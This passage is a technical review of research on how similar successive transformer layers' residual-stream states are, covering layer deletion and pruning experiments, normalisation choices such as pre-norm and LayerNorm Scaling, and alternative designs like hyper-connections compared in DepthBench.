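*Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) measures how straight a token's path through the layers is in more than 30 language models. It rescales every layer's step to length 1 and divides the number of steps by the distance between the path's start and end. A straight path scores 1, and L perpendicular steps score √L. The average score was 6.54 before training and 4.25 after. Perpendicular steps in a 43-layer model would score about 6.54, and an average cosine of only about 0.03 between those steps would lower the score to 4.25. The norm grew exponentially only in trained models, whereas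 the steps of untrained models were about equally long.

### Checkpoints and benchmark scores

The OLMo 2 models' gaps changed little during training. The 1B model had a gap of about 40% after 21 billion tokens, and the 13B model stayed between 40% and 43% from initialisation to 5 trillion tokens. Gahtan and colleagues describe this as a regime that the models establish early. But the 13B model's gap was about the same before training, so training may have had little effect on its score.

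In Pythia 1.4B, by contrast, the gap fell from 44% after 2 billion training tokens to 26% after 300 billion. The final gap is 42% when token vectors are rescaled to equal length, so much of the fall may be due to the first token's vector growing longer during training. Rescaling the token vectors at the earlier checkpoints would test this.

Among the five Qwen3.5 models, those with lower effective depth relative to their number of layers did better on MMLU (correlation −0.90) and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions (−0.91). This is weak evidence, because the five models come from one family and the better ones are also larger and mostly deeper. Effective depth itself rises from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.34 in the largest, so the correlations are negative only because effective depth is divided by the number of layers. Gahtan and colleagues don't present the score as a measure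 of capability.

### Weakening the residual connection

To test whether the residual connection causes the similarity, Gahtan and colleagues trained a 12-layer character-level model on Shakespeare's text. The model multiplied the stream by a constant γ before adding each sublayer's output. This happens twice per layer, so a layer's input shrinks by a factor of γ² by the end of the layer.

| γ | Share of the old state left after one layer | Loss after 5,000 steps | Effective depth | CKA between successive layers | Same CKA if updates were unrelated |
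|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.76 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.35 | 1.49 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 3.35 | 3.22 | 0.52 | 0.00 |

(The last column follows from the same calculation as the reference, with the old state shrinking at every sublayer.)

At γ = 0.75, effective depth hardly changed and the model trained well. Its loss was lower than the standard model's only because the standard model reached 1.56 at step 1,500 and then overfitted. At γ = 0.5 and 0.25, effective depth rose, but the models learned little more than how often each character occurs, which gives a loss of about 3.35.

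Gahtan and colleagues conclude that the residual connection contributes to the similarity, and that avoiding it can conflict with stable training. The first conclusion is sound, since effective depth rose in every run with γ at 0.5 or below. But the connection can't be the whole cause. At γ = 0.75, only 56% of the old state remains after each layer, yet the CKA is 0.95, whereas unrelated updates would give 0.31. The layers must be adding updates that preserve the arrangement of the inputs.

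The second conclusion is less certain because the experiment covers four values of γ, two or three runs of each, and a single learning rate. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) does report that multiplying the shortcut by 0.5 impedes the signal in image networks. But *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (Babariya, 2026) shows that such failures can depend heavily on the code. Babariya removed residual connections entirely from small models trained on the same kind of text. In one implementation, removing either the attention or the MLP connection left the loss at about 3.35. In another, models that kept only the attention connection reached a loss of 1.58, while those that kept only the MLP connection still failed. Babariya couldn't identify which difference between the two programs caused the different results.

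## Removing layers to test whether a small change means a small role

Researchers often treat a layer as dispensable if it barely changes the residual stream's direction. For example, *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) labels some layers "idle" because their adjacent-layer cosine similarity is above 0.95.

Deleting a layer that changes the residual stream only slightly tests whether its role is also small. Gromov and colleagues expect the deletion to be harmless because, if the layer adds only something small to the state, passing on the old state should change the next layer's output only slightly. They expect more damage from deleting an early layer, because more layers then work from altered input. Their argument also requires that no later layer turn the small difference into a large one.

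### Deleting a quarter of the layers

Men and colleagues rank layers by Block Influence and delete the lowest-scoring ones without retraining the model. They deleted 10 of the 40 layers of Llama 2 13B. According to their text, its MMLU score fell only from 55.0 to 52.2, and their results table gives an even smaller drop, to 54.7. The table covers four models and 13 tests, including XSum, which asks for summaries:

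| Model | Parameters removed | Average score retained | MMLU | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.1% | 86% | 45.4 → 44.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24.6% | 92% | 55.0 → 54.7 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 24.2% | 85% | 53.9 → 45.8 | 20.8 → 0.04 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 24.7% | 87% | 59.5 → 52.1 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

Both 7B models almost completely lost the ability to write summaries. Men and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate when a model generates text, and that larger models withstand this better. When they replaced the deleted layers of Llama 2 7B with small MLPs and retrained, its XSum score rose only to 4.9.

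The average scores understate the harm from deleting layers because they include tests on which the full model was already at chance, so deletions could hardly lower its score. Before any deletion, Llama 2 7B scored 33% on CMNLI, which has three possible answers, and 50% on WSC, which has two.

MMLU scores also don't reflect all of the damage from deleting layers. When Men and colleagues deleted 9 of 32 layers from a version of Llama 2 7B with 4-bit weights, its MMLU score stayed at 43, but its perplexity rose from 8 to 41. (A model that always split its probability equally among 8 tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 8.) Deleting the deepest layers first, which requires no similarity measurement, also worked well on MMLU, although it gave worse perplexity than choosing layers by Block Influence.

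### Deleting a block and retraining

Scoring layers one at a time doesn't show whether their changes to the residual stream's direction add up or cancel. Gromov and colleagues therefore choose the number of layers to delete, n, and compute the angular distance between the states at the start and end of every block of n consecutive layers. They then delete the block with the smallest distance.

The deletion creates a mismatch because the layer after the gap receives a state from n layers earlier. A step called healing then trains small additional matrices on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text to repair the mismatch, while the original weights stay fixed.

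They tested seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. With healing, MMLU accuracy stayed fairly steady up to a threshold and then fell sharply to the 25% expected from guessing. The threshold was about 45% to 55% of layers removed for Llama 2 models, 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for Qwen models. Healing only modestly improved MMLU scores, but it greatly improved next-token prediction. The healed models' loss rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, even past the MMLU threshold.

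Gromov and colleagues compared their similarity-based method with simply deleting the deepest layers except the last one. Without healing (retraining after the deletion), the simpler method quickly reduced Llama 2 70B's accuracy to chance. With healing, the two methods performed almost equally well. Similarity therefore helps identify layers that a model can skip without healing. Good performance after healing is weaker evidence about the deleted layers, because the remaining layers may have adapted.

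In Llama 2 70B, deleting any layers reduced scores on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, but scores on a version of MMLU in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering stayed steady at first. Gromov and colleagues conclude that deeper layers may matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge.

These results don't fit the idea that accumulating errors are the main problem. Scores fell immediately on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, but were robust on the version of MMLU that requires a written explanation. However, the full model scored only about 43% on that version, compared with 69% on ordinary MMLU, so the score had less room to fall.

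*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) reports that removing eight attention or eight MLP sublayers from Mistral 7B barely lowered its performance on multiple-choice and retrieval tasks, but caused its performance on generation tasks to collapse. A good multiple-choice score after a layer is removed can therefore be evidence that the model doesn't need that layer to choose answers, but not that the layer is unnecessary in general.

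### Deleting or swapping single layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, without retraining. On a million tokens of text, the altered models' most likely next token matched the original model's 72% to 95% of the time. Deeper models were more robust to these changes.

Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic for performance. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) likewise found that deleting any single layer except the first barely raised perplexity.

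Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections let a model develop many parallel paths to the same prediction, so other layers can compensate for a missing one. A model could then tolerate the loss of a layer that is normally useful. The swaps support this because, in the middle layers, they did less harm than deletions. If those layers did nothing, both changes would be equally harmless. The results suggest that a layer's output is useful even when it arrives slightly early or late.

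A 95% match rate can also hide a lot of damage in longer texts. If each token had an independent 5% chance of changing, a 50-token answer would stay the same only 8% of the time. Many changes would be harmless, such as a switch to a synonym, but one wrong digit can make a calculation wrong.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that deleting certain single layers sharply reduced scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a programming test, but left XSum scores largely stable. The layers with this effect differed between models and tasks. Csordás and colleagues also found that skipping late layers can change predictions, even though those layers barely change the residual stream's direction.

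### How a small change can become decisive

In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove that a layer with low Block Influence doesn't necessarily play a small role. For any set of distinct labelled texts and any small positive number ε, they show how to construct a transformer that labels every text correctly and whose lowest-scoring layer has a Block Influence of exactly ε. Removing that layer makes the transformer label every text incorrectly.

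The construction needs a critical layer that makes a small change, which a later layer amplifies. It also needs other layers to make large changes in directions that don't affect the answer, so that they score higher than the critical layer.

A model with three coordinates and three layers, adapted from their proof, shows both ingredients. It answers A if the first coordinate of the final state is larger than the second, and B if it is smaller. Suppose the correct answer is A. The first layer adds 100 to the third coordinate. The second layer adds 1 to the first coordinate. The third layer multiplies the first coordinate by 101 and subtracts 100 from the third.

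| | Full model | Without the second layer | Without the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| After the first layer | (0, 1, 100) | (0, 1, 100) | – |
| After the second layer | (1, 1, 100) | – | (1, 1, 0) |
| After the third layer | (101, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (101, 1, −100) |
| Answer | A | B | A |

In the full model, the second layer rotates the residual stream by 0.6 degrees, which gives it a Block Influence of 0.00005, compared with 0.99 for the first and third layers. Yet the model answers wrongly without the second layer and still answers correctly without the first. Pruning layers by similarity would therefore remove the second layer, even though it is the only one that makes the model choose A.

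The example leaves out normalisation, but adding it wouldn't prevent the effect. RMSNorm would divide the state (1, 1, 100) by about 58 before the third layer receives it, and weights 58 times as large in that layer would cancel the division.

Trained models do amplify some inputs this strongly, since a single MLP can produce massive activations from a state of ordinary size. But the theorem only shows that a suitable transformer exists, using weights chosen by hand, so how often training produces such layers has to be measured.

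A layer can also matter without changing the stream's direction. Suppose a layer doubles the stream's length from 10 to 20, and later layers add a perpendicular vector of length 20. The final state is then at 45 degrees to the original direction. If the doubling layer is removed and the later layers still add the same vector, the angle is 63 degrees. The doubling layer has a Block Influence of zero, but removing it gives the later layers' output more relative weight in the final state.

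Averaging over tokens can hide a layer's effect as well. If a layer rotated the first of 4,096 token vectors by 90 degrees and left the rest unchanged, its Block Influence would be 0.00024. Because the first token is often an attention sink, the change could affect the whole text.

### How well similarity predicts the damage

To see whether similarity misleads in trained models, Hinostroza and colleagues deleted single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo models and measured the loss of accuracy on ten datasets. Their score for a layer is

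1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

where chance is the accuracy of random guessing, and an accuracy below chance counts as equal to it. If deleting a layer lowers accuracy on a four-option test from 65% to 45%, the layer scores 0.5. A negative score means that the model does better without the layer.

They left out the first two and last two layers, which clearly matter, and compared the remaining 28 layers' Block Influence with the change in accuracy:

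| Model | Correlation | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | −0.46 | 21% |
| Mistral | −0.23 | 5% |
| OLMo | −0.15 | 2% |

The share is the square of the correlation. The negative correlations mean that deleting layers that turn the stream more tends to lower accuracy more, as the usual inference predicts. However, the relationship is weak in two of the three models. The clearest exception is OLMo's layer 16, which has low Block Influence, but deleting it reduced accuracy by 66% on average and lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge to chance level.

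The correlations understate how well similarity works across the whole model, because they exclude the layers it identifies most easily. They also pool all ten datasets. Block Influence hardly varies between datasets, whereas the damage from deleting a layer varies a lot. Without layer 14, for instance, OLMo lost about 41% of its accuracy on the mathematics dataset MathInstruct but only about 1% on the programming dataset CodeAlpaca. A score that is the same for every task could not predict both results. Comparing Block Influence with the average damage from deleting each layer would be a fairer test of whether it measures general importance.

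The two scores also come from different inputs. Hinostroza and colleagues computed Block Influence on examples joined into sequences that filled the model's context window, but measured accuracy by running each example separately. The difference may weaken the correlations slightly, although Block Influence is so stable across datasets that the input probably matters little.

Hinostroza and colleagues also report that ranking layers by similarity gave the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This figure makes similarity look worse than it is, because it counts even a one-place difference among 28 ranks as an error. A random ranking would be wrong 96.4% of the time (27 out of 28).

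Their count of larger errors, 53.6%, is more informative because it ignores small differences in rank. Whether it beats chance depends on how large a difference they ignore:

| Largest rank difference ignored | Larger errors expected from a random ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | 77% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 7 | 54% |

Similarity did much better than chance with a tolerance of three places, but no better than chance with a tolerance of seven. Layer 16 is stronger evidence than either percentage, because its low score accompanied a large and consistent loss.

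### Where similarity still works

For choosing which layers to delete to make a model smaller, similarity is easier to measure than accuracy, which requires examples with known answers and a separate run for each deleted layer. Hinostroza and colleagues needed about 9 minutes on average to choose and delete a quarter of Llama 3 8B using similarity, and 4.6 hours using accuracy.

Using accuracy to choose which layers to delete gave better results when it could be measured on questions like those in the final tests. The table shows average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests with a quarter of the model deleted, compared with 70.0% for the full model.

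| Data for choosing the layers | Chosen by similarity | Chosen by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions for each test separately | 59.5% | 67.5% |
| A mixture of training questions for all eight | 60.1% | 65.0% |
| General web text | 59.7% | 50.2% |

With general web text, similarity was clearly better. Hinostroza and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the text and the tests. Similarity probably also benefits from having more information, since it uses every token, while their accuracy score on web text depends only on whether the model predicts the last token of each example correctly, so 1,500 examples give 1,500 right-or-wrong results.

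Retraining also narrows the gap between choosing layers by accuracy and choosing them by similarity. With a quarter of the layers removed and the model retrained on each task, both methods averaged about 73% accuracy. Hinostroza and colleagues call random deletion competitive at this stage, but it averaged only about 63%, so choosing by similarity works better than choosing at random. With half the layers removed, choosing by accuracy was better than choosing by similarity even after retraining.

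These results support using similarity to choose which layers to remove when the future task is unknown. They don't show that those layers do nothing, since removing them lowered the model's score by about ten percentage points before retraining.

The choice of score can also change conclusions about what deep layers do. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the experiment on reasoning tasks with Llama 3 8B, choosing layers by their effect on each task. The model could lose 22% of its layers and still retain more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag, and losing two layers barely affected GSM8K. The immediate damage that Gromov and colleagues saw may therefore partly reflect which layers they deleted. But Hinostroza and colleagues also used a different procedure, deleting layers one at a time and recomputing the scores after each deletion. When they used this procedure with similarity scores, accuracy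 on HellaSwag also fell less abruptly.

### What layer removal fails to measure

Accuracy after a deletion measures importance more directly than similarity does, but it is noisy. Suppose deleting a layer changes whether 50 of 500 answers are right, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Chance alone would typically shift accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points. If deleting any of many middle layers changes accuracy by about that much, the order of those layers is partly random, and even a perfect measure of importance would often disagree with it. Hinostroza and colleagues found that about 500 examples were enough to separate important from unimportant layers in Llama 3 8B, but this doesn't make every layer's rank reliable.

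The effect of deleting a layer also depends on the task. Deleting layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on MathInstruct by about 25% and lowered it on CodeAlpaca by about 6%. On these two datasets, as on web text, accuracy means predicting the last token of each example correctly. A large change in accuracy could therefore reflect how the model ends a solution rather than whether it can solve the problem.

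Deleting layers one at a time can make two layers seem unimportant when each can supply the same necessary information. Deleting either one does no harm, but deleting both removes the information. Hinostroza and colleagues saw signs of this in Mistral. When they deleted eight layers at once, chosen by individual scores on MathInstruct, accuracy fell to 0.22. When they recomputed the scores after every deletion, they chose different layers and accuracy was 0.44. Layer 17 was only moderately important at first but became highly important after they had deleted some later layers.

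Recomputing the scores helps but still considers only one deletion at a time. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) instead estimates layers' contributions jointly. Its method reduced Llama 2 7B to 5.5 billion parameters, and the pruned model averaged 52.3% on eight multiple-choice tests, compared with 50.5% for Shortened-LLaMA, an earlier layer-deletion method. This modest improvement is consistent with layers depending on one another.

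Deletion can also exaggerate a layer's role. Later layers may fail only because a component shared by all tokens is missing, as in the experiment that removed old outputs from GPT-2 XL's stream. Replacing the layer's update with its average over many tokens would test this. If the model still fails, the layer must be supplying information that differs between tokens, even if it barely changes the stream's direction.

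## Changing the architecture to change the curves

In pre-norm models, the growing norm of the stream could be why deleting late layers often does little harm, or the two could just occur together. To find out, researchers train models whose layers write to the stream differently, then measure the statistics and the loss.

### Pre-norm and post-norm during training

Men and colleagues trained a pre-norm and a post-norm model, each with 32 layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream, and tracked the cosine similarity between adjacent layers during training. The similarity tended to be higher in the pre-norm model. But the post-norm run diverged after about 26 billion of the planned 200 billion tokens, so they could not compare fully trained models. Both runs used the same learning-rate schedule, which may have suited the pre-norm model better.

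Some of the difference in cosine similarity between post-norm and pre-norm models exists before training. Post-norm resets the stream's length after every sublayer, so updates don't shrink relative to the stream as depth increases. Under the assumptions Xiong and colleagues used for untrained models, the cosine similarity across a whole layer would be between 0.58 and 0.82 at every depth, compared with about 0.98 at layer 30 of a pre-norm model.

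Men and colleagues also deleted a quarter of the layers from Mamba 2.8B and RWKV 7B, two pre-norm language models that aren't transformers. Mamba kept 90% of its average score and RWKV 73%. Mamba's figure overstates how well it held up, because its MMLU score was already near chance before the deletion. Still, the gap suggests that pre-norm alone doesn't determine how many layers a model can lose.

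### The curse of depth

In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that pre-norm is the root cause of ineffective deep layers. They removed single layers from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models and found that many of the deeper ones barely affected MMLU scores. In BERT-Large, a post-norm model, the deep layers mattered more than the early ones. BERT differs from the others in many ways, so they also trained two Llama-style models with 130 million parameters that differed only in their normalisation. The layers that changed the stream least, and whose removal did the least harm, came late in the pre-norm model and early in the post-norm one.

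This is good evidence that the position of the normalisation affects which layers a model can do without. It is weaker evidence about norm growth, because the two designs also differ in how strongly gradients reach each layer.

Some of the reported similarities are also lower than they sound. In Qwen3 8B, nearly half of the layers had an angular distance below 0.2 from the previous layer, but a distance of 0.2 is an angle of 36 degrees, or a cosine similarity of 0.81.

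Their theoretical argument concerns the derivative of a sublayer's output state with respect to its input state x, which describes how the output responds to a small change in x:

I + (∂f/∂LN(x)) · (∂LN(x)/∂x)

The identity matrix I comes from the residual connection, and f is the attention or MLP function. Normalisation divides by the standard deviation σ of the stream's coordinates, so the second term shrinks as σ grows. Multiplying over all layers, they bound the response of the final state to the first by a product of factors

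1 + A/σ_l + B/σ_l²

where A and B are constants. If the variance σ² grows exponentially with depth, the product stays below a fixed limit however many layers the model has. From this they conclude that very deep layers behave almost like the identity map, which returns its input unchanged.

The exponential case doesn't fit the rest of the derivation. The variance formula multiplies σ² by about 1 + 1/σ at each layer, which adds about σ. Taken literally, this makes the variance grow with the square of the depth. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) agrees with Xiong and colleagues that the variance grows linearly before training. Exponential growth requires later layers to write longer updates, and if they did, A and B would probably not be constant.

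A layer can also change the stream substantially when its derivative is close to the identity. For example, a layer that adds the same long vector to every state has a derivative of exactly I, but it may rotate every state by a large angle.

Sun and colleagues plotted the derivatives for Llama 2 7B, and in their plots the off-diagonal entries get smaller with depth. Small entries can still add up. If a change of size 1 in one coordinate changes each of the other 4,095 coordinates by only 0.01, the combined change in those coordinates has a length of 0.64. The plots also average over tokens, so entries with opposite signs for different tokens would cancel.

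### Shrinking the inputs of later layers

To slow the growth, Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of both sublayers in layer l by 1/√l. At layer 16, for example, the input is a quarter of its usual length. In a 130-million-parameter model, the scaling greatly reduced the variance of the later layers' outputs after 10,000 training steps. Models of up to 7 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens also had a lower loss with the scaling than with ordinary pre-norm.

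The scaling shrinks late layers' updates as well as the stream, so it isn't obvious why it should make those layers contribute more. Suppose the embedding and all unscaled updates have length 1 and are mutually orthogonal, and that each sublayer's output is proportional to its input. At layer 32, the relative update size is then 0.177 without the scaling and 0.079 with it. The adjacent-layer cosine rises from 0.985 to 0.997, so late layers start training with less influence on the stream's direction. Training can reverse this, since a weight matrix √l times as large would cancel the scaling exactly.

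*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that LayerNorm Scaling was no better than the baseline on three measures of how much models use their depth, and that disturbing later layers had smaller effects on the layers above. The paper concludes that the method concentrates computation in earlier layers. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training used their depth more, with or without the scaling.

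LayerNorm Scaling also did poorly in very deep models. When Srivastava and Kanan trained models with up to 512 layers, its loss got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-norm improved up to 256. Those runs all used a learning rate of 0.001. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that LayerNorm Scaling works best at 0.01, five times the best rate for pre-norm. But Srivastava and Kanan also tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and they attribute the differences to the methods themselves.

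A lower norm curve can therefore accompany a lower loss without any increase in the use of late layers.

### Separating length from direction

Figliolia and Millidge go further and remove the norm's influence on the updates. They argue partly that weight decay keeps late layers' updates too small relative to the growing stream. This effect matters less if large outputs come mainly from the normalisation gains, as *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) suggests.

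A layer also can't match its output to each token's norm. To see how much this matters, Figliolia and Millidge grouped tokens whose states pointed in similar directions, and found that norms within a group commonly varied by 20% to 30% either side of the average. An orthogonal update that turns a token of average norm by 11 degrees would turn a token with 75% of that norm by 15 degrees, and one with 127% by 9 degrees.

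Their norm-agnostic network changes each sublayer's update as follows:

1. The model stores the stream's direction as a vector of length √d and its norm as a separate number.
2. The sublayer computes its output from the direction, and the model subtracts the output's coordinate mean.
3. The model removes the part of the output that is parallel to the stream and rescales the rest to length √d.
4. It multiplies the result by α_l · m_l. The number α_l is learned for each sublayer. The gate m_l lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how well the token's direction matches a set of learned directions.
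5. It adds the result to the direction vector, rescales the sum to length √d, and multiplies the stored norm by the growth factor.

A simpler version, which only multiplied each output by the current norm, was unstable. Its outputs pointed partly along the stream, so the norm grew exponentially.

In the final design, every update is orthogonal to the stream and has a relative size of α_l · m_l. The growth factor is √(1 + α_l² m_l²), and the cosine between successive states is its reciprocal. If α_l · m_l is 0.2, for example, the growth factor is 1.02 and the cosine is 0.98. The norm no longer dilutes later updates and only affects the final prediction, where a larger norm makes the model more confident.

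Figliolia and Millidge tested this on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of a layer's MLPs. The models had 18 to 40 layers and 900 million parameters, of which each token used 150 million. After 50 billion training tokens, the norm-agnostic models had a lower loss at every depth, and the advantage grew with depth. At 22 layers the loss was 2.337, against 2.355 for the ordinary model. HellaSwag accuracy rose from 50.8% to 51.7% at 18 layers and from 51.5% to 53.4% at 40, but results on the other tests were mixed.

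In the trained norm-agnostic models, each layer turned the stream by a similar amount on average, so the total turn grew in proportion to the number of layers. It grew more slowly in the ordinary models. Equal updates at right angles would also produce slower growth, with the total turn increasing roughly as the square root of the number of layers.

The results support the argument, but the ordinary models lacked the separate norm, the gate, the centring and the removal of parallel components. Any of these could have lowered the loss. The gate, for instance, lets a sublayer contribute almost nothing for tokens where its output isn't useful. Figliolia and Millidge suspect that this is why attention sinks were much weaker in their model.

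The design also lets the model skip sublayers that would make only a small turn, because it can calculate the angle before running them. Figliolia and Millidge trained models to skip a sublayer when its turn would be small relative to the largest it could make, and to add a fixed learned vector instead. At a skipping rate of 40%, the loss rose by 0.039, compared with about 0.088 in ordinary models with a separately learned skipping rule. A small turn is therefore a useful guide to which sublayers to skip in models trained to skip on that basis, but existing models are not trained this way.

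### More than one path through the layers

Wang and colleagues compared ten designs under the same conditions. Their main models all had about 400 million parameters but ranged from 16 layers with 1,216 coordinates to 70 layers with 640. They trained each model on about 8 billion tokens and tuned the learning rate for each design.

Besides ordinary pre-norm, four of the designs change only normalisation and scaling. They are LayerNorm Scaling, a design that normalises both the inputs and outputs of sublayers, and two versions of post-norm, DeepNorm and KEEL, which enlarge the old stream before adding the new output. The other five change how information travels between layers:

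- **Hyper-connections** keep four streams per token instead of one. Each sublayer reads a weighted sum of the streams and writes its output to all of them with different weights, and a small matrix mixes the streams. The weights are partly learned constants and partly depend on the token.
- **Constrained hyper-connections** (mHC) keep the reading and writing weights positive and make the rows and columns of the mixing matrix each sum to about 1. The aim is to make training more stable.
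- **Attention over earlier layers** (AttnRes) stores the output of every sublayer. The next sublayer receives a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier outputs, with weights that add up to 1 and depend on the token.
- **Block attention over earlier layers** saves memory by adding up the outputs within about eight blocks of layers, so that later layers choose between block totals.
- **Mixture-of-depths attention** (MoDA) keeps the ordinary stream but lets the attention sublayers also read information stored for the same token at earlier layers.

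### Cosines for several streams

With four streams, there is no single vector to compare before and after a layer. Wang and colleagues join the streams end to end into a vector with 4d coordinates. If h_1 to h_4 are the streams before the layer and k_1 to k_4 the streams after it, the cosine is

(h_1 · k_1 + … + h_4 · k_4) / (‖H‖ ‖K‖)

where H and K are the joined vectors. With only one stream, this is the usual definition. With several, a stream with a large norm counts more than the others, even if later layers hardly read it.

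The joined cosine can also fall when the layer adds nothing. Suppose a model has two streams, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a layer swaps them. The joined vector changes from (1, 0, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1, 0), so the cosine is 0. The streams sum to (1, 1) before and after the swap, so if the next sublayer reads that sum, its input hasn't changed. Reporting the cosine between the inputs to successive sublayers alongside the joined cosine would help separate new content from rearrangement.

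For models with attention over earlier layers, Wang and colleagues compare the weighted averages of those layers' stored outputs. These averages can also change even when the stored outputs stay the same. If the outputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the weights change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the cosine between the two averages is 0.22. The difference between successive averages is therefore no longer the update that a layer added.

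### What DepthBench found

In pre-norm models and the four designs that change only normalisation and scaling, states became broadly similar across the later layers. Hyper-connections and attention over earlier layers produced larger angular distances, which varied irregularly from layer to layer. Constrained hyper-connections showed this pattern more mildly. With block attention, states changed little within blocks and sharply between them.

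Wang and colleagues also skipped layers, using the measure of changed updates from Csordás and colleagues, and swapped pairs of layers. They left out cases where the skipped layer, or the earlier of the two swapped layers, was in the first quarter of the model. The table gives the share of the remaining pairs in 32-layer models where skipping one layer changed the other's update by more than 45%, or where swapping the two changed the loss by more than 15%:

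| Design | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Strong effect of skipping | Strong effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% | 8% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% | 35% |
| Attention over earlier layers | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% | 46% |

With the number of parameters fixed, adding layers made the pre-norm model worse, while the other two kept improving up to 70 layers.

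The skipping results may exaggerate the difference. With hyper-connections and attention over earlier layers, the change from one state to the next also includes changes in how the model mixes older outputs, so skipping a layer can alter this measurement even if the later layer's output stays the same. The swapping results avoid this problem because they are based on the loss.

KEEL tests the role of norm growth by normalising the stream after almost every sublayer, so the norm can't build up with depth. Its states were still broadly similar, and its late layers had no stronger effects than those of the pre-norm model. This is probably because KEEL multiplies the old stream by the number of sublayers, which is 64 in a 32-layer model. An output with the same norm as the unscaled stream can then rotate the stream by at most 0.9 degrees. Updates can therefore be small relative to the stream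 without any norm growth, and preventing that growth isn't enough to make late layers matter more.

### Lower similarity and better models

Hyper-connections and attention over earlier layers both gave lower layer-to-layer similarity and lower loss at nearly equal compute. According to Wang and colleagues' formulas, the two designs add only about 1% to the arithmetic of a 32-layer model at the training length of 2,048 tokens. Compared with the pre-norm model of the same shape, loss was 0.083 lower with hyper-connections and 0.064 lower with attention over earlier layers. The overhead was larger in practice. When the models processed 4,096-token texts, hyper-connections took the most GPU time and attention over earlier layers used the most memory.

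Lower similarity may be a by-product of whatever improved these models. Both designs give layers more ways to retrieve earlier outputs, which could reduce the loss directly and also make successive states differ more. Hyper-connections already had a 0.030 advantage at 16 layers, so the benefit doesn't come only from making very deep models work.

Other results from *DepthBench* are also reasons not to treat low similarity as the goal. With hyper-connections, much as with pre-norm, removing a single layer other than the first usually did little harm to accuracy on a science test. The constrained version of hyper-connections performed well but was best at 24 layers, and its four streams became nearly identical as the model mixed them repeatedly. Block attention was best at 20 layers, and in its 32-layer version the first eight layers contributed almost nothing to one another's inputs.

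The pattern is less certain in larger models. At 1.6 billion parameters, models with attention over earlier layers still benefited from depth, but those with hyper-connections showed no clear improvement. Wang and colleagues think hyper-connections may need more careful learning-rate tuning at that size. The learning rate also affects the similarity measurements, and most of the designs' angular distances come from runs with the same learning rate.

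Figliolia and Millidge came closest to changing the cosine on its own. They tried starting values of α_l = 1/l^p, which set how far each layer can turn the stream at the beginning of training:

| p | Largest turn at l = 32 | Cosine at that turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 22.8° | 0.922 |
| 0.5 | 10.0° | 0.985 |
| 0.75 | 4.2° | 0.997 |

The best results came from p = 0.5, which reproduces the rising cosine similarity produced by equal updates at right angles. Making late layers turn the stream more at the start of training didn't help. Because α_l can change during training, these results don't show how far late layers should turn the stream in a finished model. Training the same network with α_l and the gate fixed at several different values would test that more directly.
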